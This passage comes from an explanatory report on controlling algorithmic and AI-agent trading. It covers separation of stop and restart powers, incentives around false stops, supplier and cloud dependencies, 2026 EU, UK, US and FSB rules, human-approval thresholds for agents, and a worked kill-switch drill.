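| Stop the whole firm | The senior risk manager on duty, or a named deputy | Automatic stops keep working in the meantime |
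| Restart | A risk manager and a trader together | The software refuses a restart with one approval |

The senior risk manager who decides on a firm-wide stop needs a deputy to cover meetings and holidays. If staff can reach the manager 95% of the time, the firm has nobody to make the decision for about 107 trading hours a year. A deputy who is equally easy to reach cuts that to about five hours, provided their absences don't tend to coincide, as they would if both attended the same meetings.

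A person judged on trading profit should not hold all these powers. Suppose a trader receives 10% of a strategy's profit as a bonus and pays nothing towards its losses. The firm has stopped the strategy after a fault and hasn't found the cause. Restarting it now has a 95% chance of earning €100,000 by the end of the day and a 5% chance of repeating the fault and losing €4 million. On average the firm would lose €105,000, while the trader's bonus would grow by €9,500. The trader might still hold back for fear of losing the job, but the firm shouldn't have to rely on that. If the same trader can also raise the limits and release new versions, the firm could suffer another loss without anyone else having approved any of these decisions.

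Traders should have some role in checking the controls, because they often know best how a strategy should behave. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which US banking regulators issued in April 2026, describes "effective challenge" as a review by experts who are independent and have enough standing to get a model changed. Independent reviewers who lack expertise achieve little. Mondaq's *FCA Findings Following UK Review Of Algorithmic Trading Controls* notes that compliance staff at some of the ten firms in the FCA's 2025 review knew too little about algorithmic trading, or were too little involved in it, to oversee it well.

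Risk managers have the opposite bias. They gain nothing from a profitable restart and may be blamed for a bad one, so they may leave a sound system off for too long. A deadline for each restart decision, with written reasons for any extension, makes it harder to leave the system off by default.

### The fear of stopping for nothing

Staff may hesitate to stop a system even when the rules allow it, because everyone can see who ordered an unnecessary stop and what it cost, while someone who waits too long can blame the software.

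Suppose waiting through a real fault would cost the firm €500,000, while a false stop would cost €50,000. The firm is better off stopping whenever the chance of a real fault is above about 9%. A trader who expects twice as much blame for stopping over a false fault as for waiting through a real one would stop only if that chance were above about 67%. Between 9% and 67%, the trader would wait even though the firm would be better off stopping.

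A written promise not to punish false stops helps, but traders will also notice if a false stop reduces their bonus, so the firm can charge the cost to a central budget instead of the desk's profit. When it reviews incidents, it should judge people on what they knew at the time, and question decisions to wait as closely as decisions to stop. If one person makes many false stops, the firm should first check the alarms that person is responding to.

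### Bought-in models and cloud services

ESMA says a firm that buys an algorithm remains fully and solely responsible for meeting the EU rules. If one company's algorithm generates orders and another firm executes them, ESMA treats the executing firm as an algorithmic trader. Both have duties if both are investment firms engaged in algorithmic trading. A broker that gives a client direct access to a trading venue is also responsible for that client's compliance. If the client isn't an investment firm, such as a private investor running an AI agent, the broker alone is responsible.

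If a firm uses another company's software and cannot meet some technical requirements itself, ESMA accepts a contract in which the supplier promises to meet them, but the firm is still responsible for the result. The firm must also help to set the limits, even if it has outsourced risk management to another company in its group.

ESMA is stricter about stopping an algorithm, which the firm should be able to do without the supplier's consent or intervention. A supplier's promise to stop it on request is therefore not enough. If a contract gives the supplier 15 minutes to respond and the algorithm can buy €10,000 of shares a second, it could buy €9 million of shares by the deadline.

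Whether the firm can act alone depends mostly on the route the orders take.

| Arrangement | Can the firm stop it alone? |
|---|---|
| The supplier sends forecasts to the firm's own trading code | Yes, by blocking the code's orders |
| The supplier runs the algorithm, but orders pass through the firm's gateway | Yes, if the firm can also cancel resting orders itself |
| The supplier sends orders straight to the venue under the firm's name | Only if the firm has its own access to the venue's kill switch |
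| The supplier also runs the gateway and the stop button | Not if the supplier's system fails, unless the firm has a separate route to the venue |

Even when a kill switch works, staff may hesitate to use it if the contract treats a suspension as a breach or charges a fee for one. The contract should let the firm suspend trading at any time without penalty and run unannounced drills. The firm also needs access to test results and logs, and advance notice of changes to the model.

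A supplier may refuse to reveal its code, training data or methods. The Federal Reserve acknowledges this in its guidance but still expects banks to validate the models they buy and compare their output with real results. A trading firm can do the same by testing each new version on a fixed set of market situations, as described earlier.

Cloud hosting creates a dependence that is easier to miss. If the AI, the gateway and the kill switch run in one cloud account, an outage or a locked account disables them together and leaves the firm's resting orders at the venue. The firm should keep the kill switch and a copy of the order inventory with another provider or on its own premises. It can test this by blocking its staff from the main account for an hour and asking them to cancel an order.

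### Which rules apply in late 2026

No major rulebook has separate controls for AI that trades. Firms have to combine binding rules that predate today's AI agents with newer guidance that regulators cannot directly enforce.

| Text | Legal force | What it means for AI in trading |
|---|---|---|
| RTS 6, in its EU and UK versions | Binding | Applies to trading algorithms with or without AI |
| ESMA's briefing, February 2026 | Not binding | Supervisors should check how a firm's yearly self-assessment deals with AI |
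| EU AI Act | Binding | Algorithmic trading is outside the high-risk category |
| US guidance SR 26-2, April 2026 | Not enforceable | Covers many forecasting models but not generative or agentic AI |
| Financial Stability Board practices, October 2026 | Not binding | Agents should need human approval in defined, risky situations |

ESMA's briefing isn't subject to "comply or explain", under which an authority must give reasons for departing from guidance. A firm can therefore reject ESMA's advice, but it must still follow the RTS 6 rules that the advice interprets. For example, RTS 6 requires compliance staff to have a general understanding of how the firm's algorithms work. ESMA concludes that algorithms should be explainable and that the firm must be able to explain how AI affects their decisions. That goes further than the wording of the rule, and a firm using a large neural network could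 reasonably dispute how much it has to explain.

ESMA also confirms that algorithmic trading with AI is currently outside the high-risk category of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. The EU reviews that category every year, so this could change. Other parts of the Act may apply already, such as transparency duties for systems meant to deal directly with the public. Glah (2026) explains in *The AI Act is coming for your trading system* that the duties for high-risk systems have moved to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Glah, who runs a company in this field, does not use the new dates to suggest that trading systems fall under the high-risk rules.

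The Federal Reserve and two other banking regulators issued guidance on model risk in April, which the Federal Reserve numbers SR 26-2. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", but the guidance covers other AI models. The regulators expect banks to use their general risk management to choose controls for anything the guidance omits. They will not criticize a bank merely for ignoring the guidance, but they may act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

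*Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, complains that the omission leaves banks to work out agentic AI for themselves. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, another American Banker opinion piece, attributes the omission to the speed of change and argues that banks must still govern these tools. Both are right, since the footnote leaves the responsibility with the bank and gives it almost no detail. The footnote also doesn't define "agentic". A bank can be fairly sure that the guidance covers a network that forecasts prices and excludes a language-model agent, but a learned policy that sets its own orders could fall on either side. The guidance is for banks, mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets, so it doesn't apply to many trading firms. Brokers among them must still follow the Market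 Access Rule, whatever technology they use.

The Financial Stability Board's (FSB) work is international but creates no legal duties. The June consultation draft of its *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes the 12 practices as a menu, not an international standard. The FSB published the final version on 15 October. According to InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026), the final version asks firms to define when an agent must seek human approval and to match human oversight to the importance, risk and autonomy of each use.

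The final version also drops the draft's suggestion that firms could adapt their staff controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees", which The Standard's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026) reported in June. The board now warns that agents don't reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026). Dropping the comparison was sensible, because the threat of losing a job or a bonus restrains an employee but not an agent. A named person therefore has to answer for what an agent does.

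Recent UK changes to RTS 6, the algorithmic trading standard, have been minor. When regulators moved related rules into their own rulebooks in October 2025, they only updated the standard's cross-references (CMS, *MiFID Org Reg Moved to FCA and PRA Rulebooks*). A later FCA proposal, open for comment until 6 November 2026, would remove a marker for short sales from the records that RTS 6 requires (National Law Review, *FCA Consults on Guidance and Transitional Provisions*). Neither the update nor the proposal affects limits, testing or kill switches. The FCA's planned framework for agents in finance is separate.

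### Do autonomous agents need their own rules?

Technology-neutral rules apply to an activity, such as sending orders, whatever kind of software carries it out. Much of the industry wants to keep them. In its response to the June draft, GFMA (2026), an association of financial firms, asked for a principles-based approach and objected to making the board's practices and case studies prescriptive. Its members would bear the cost of detailed rules, but they have good arguments. Order limits work whether a person or a program chose the order, and a rule written only for AI would not have applied to the trades that caused the losses at Knight Capital and Citigroup. Definitions based on technology also go out of date, and firms can relabel their systems to avoid them.

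Breeden is less confident that the present approach will last. "Our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents", she said in June, and added that more sophisticated governance may be needed. She asked whether the existing rules are sufficient but did not propose new ones.

Rules on reviewing changes are difficult to apply to AI agents. Under ESMA's broad definition of a material change, giving an agent a new tool calls for a review. But the Financial Stability Board's final text notes that new prompts can also change what an agent does. If an agent reads a web page during the day and behaves differently afterwards, the firm has made no change that a reviewer could have approved. RTS 6 also deals mainly with orders, while an agent may send e-mails, hire outside services or move money before placing one.

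The better case is for keeping technology-neutral rules on limits, testing and stopping, and adding a few rules for agents where the existing ones have nothing to apply to. The new rules could require agents to have the separate identity, written mandate and single revocable permission described earlier. Because these rules would concern the authority a firm delegates to software, they would survive a change of technology better than a definition of "agentic AI" would.

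Breeden thinks it is unlikely to be realistic for a person to approve every action. Suppose an agent places 5,000 orders a day and a proper review takes 30 seconds. The reviews would take almost 42 hours, or a full working day for five people. If only five of those orders were wrong, reviewers would see 999 good orders for every bad one and would probably start approving orders out of habit. The firm could then blame a person for each bad order, but it would have very little extra protection against such orders.

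Human approval works better when it is rarely required. If only 2% of 5,000 orders exceed €50,000, one person can review those 100 in 50 minutes, at 30 seconds each. The threshold should also apply to the total the agent has bought since the last approval, so that it can't avoid review by splitting a large order. Other good reasons to require approval are a first trade in an unfamiliar instrument, a payment to a new recipient, or another attempt after the gateway has refused an order. According to Glah, even the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems require people who understand the system and can override or stop it, but not approval of each trade.

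### Documents an assessor should compare

An assessor may be an internal auditor, a regulator or an outside specialist. A document is useful to the assessor only if the assessor also has a second record that the document's author did not control.

| Ask for | Compare it with | Sign of a control that exists only on paper |
|---|---|---|
| The latest yearly self-assessment | The test records behind each conclusion | Conclusions without evidence, or text copied from last year |
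| The list of who may release, set limits, stop and restart | Permissions in the software | Former staff have access, or the trader on duty does not |
| Approvals of changes | The times when new versions went live | Approvals dated after the release |
| Statistics on refused orders | The gateway's own log | A limit that never triggers, and nobody knows what loss it allows |
| Supplier contracts | The route that orders and stop commands take | The only way to stop is to call the supplier |
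| Reports of past stops and drills | The venue's timestamps | Every drill took place at the same quiet hour, and none ever failed |

ESMA wants the self-assessment to go through RTS 6 article by article and state whether the firm complies with each. The risk management function is responsible for the assessment, and senior management has to approve it. Firms should also have records of testing their pre-trade controls before deployment, after major changes to the algorithm that runs them, and after any event that suggests the controls have failed.

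A small sample can miss a common problem. If 10% of changes went live without approval, a random sample of 20 changes has a 12% chance of including no unapproved changes. With a sample of 30, the chance falls to about 4%.

Documents may also describe what a firm intends to do. After its 2025 review, the FCA sought attestations, or formal confirmations of progress, from two of the ten firms, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025). An attestation makes a senior person think carefully before signing, but it doesn't show whether a kill switch reaches every order.

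### Injecting faults

Before testing the people, the assessor can introduce faults into a copy of the system in the sandbox. The copy needs the same settings as production, including permissions, because the assessor is often looking for an error in those settings.

| Injected fault | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Repeat old prices with new timestamps | The comparison with a second price source triggers an alarm |
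| Withhold the confirmation of one cancellation | The order stays "unknown" and counts against the position limit |
| Shut down every risk monitor | The gateway stops accepting new orders when its permit expires |
| Disconnect the supplier | Staff can still stop the algorithm and cancel its orders |
| Schedule an agent's sale, then stop the agent | The gateway refuses the sale |
| Restart the server after a stop | The trading program stays off |

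The assessor should also test combinations of faults, since real incidents rarely involve just one. For instance, the connection to a venue could fail while the senior risk manager cannot be reached.

### A surprise stop drill

ESMA's briefing doesn't specify a drill for the kill switch, so each firm has to design its own. Only a live drill can show whether the trader on duty will press the button. It should use a strategy with small, well-hedged positions and take place away from the opening and closing auctions. One senior risk manager has to know about it and be ready to end it, and a second trader should be available to complete any hedges. The assessor can run the drill with false readings on the firm's own monitoring screen, and should never send false orders to the venue, because they could mislead other traders.

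In a drill with illustrative figures, a strategy sends five orders a second, each for €2,000 of shares, so a faulty strategy could buy €10,000 of shares a second. The firm can bear an unwanted position of €500,000, so it has 50 seconds from the start of a fault to stop the orders. It allows five seconds for the alert, 30 for the decision and five for the action, leaving ten in reserve.

From 11:00, the monitoring screen shows the strategy buying without selling. The assessor takes the time of the last order from the venue's records and the time of the decision from the kill switch's log.

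| Measurement | Pass | Result | |
|---|---|---|---|
| From fault to alert | 5 seconds or less | 3 seconds | Pass |
| From alert to decision | 30 seconds or less | 71 seconds | Fail |
| From decision to last new order at a venue | 5 seconds or less | 2 seconds | Pass |
| Total time to last order | 50 seconds or less | 76 seconds | Fail |
| Orders still resting 10 seconds after the decision | None | 12 of 180 | Fail |
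| Time until positions match the records of the venues and clearing member | 15 minutes or less | 11 minutes | Pass |
| Attempt to restart with one approval | Refused | Refused | Pass |

The firm failed the drill. The strategy took 76 seconds to stop, and with a real fault it could have bought €760,000 of shares in that time. The software accounted for only five of those seconds. The trader spent the rest calling the head of the desk, who was on another line, for permission that the written policy did not require. When the assessor asked why, the trader said a colleague had lost part of a bonus after a false stop.

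The kill switch missed the 12 orders because the firm had opened a second session at one venue for long-dated orders and never added it to the switch's list. Those orders were worth only €24,000, but on a day with 3,000 resting orders, the same proportion would leave 200 uncancelled, worth €400,000.

The firm adds the missing session and changes how it charges for false stops. It then repeats the whole drill on another day, with a different trader and without warning. This time the decision takes 24 seconds, the last order arrives after 29 seconds in total, and no orders remain.

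Passing one drill is weak evidence that a control works. Even after 12 monthly drills without a failure, the true failure rate could be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. The firm can easily test the automatic parts hundreds of times in the sandbox. It can't drill people that often, so it should vary the hour, the staff and the fault between drills, and hold at least one on a day when the usual decision-maker is away.
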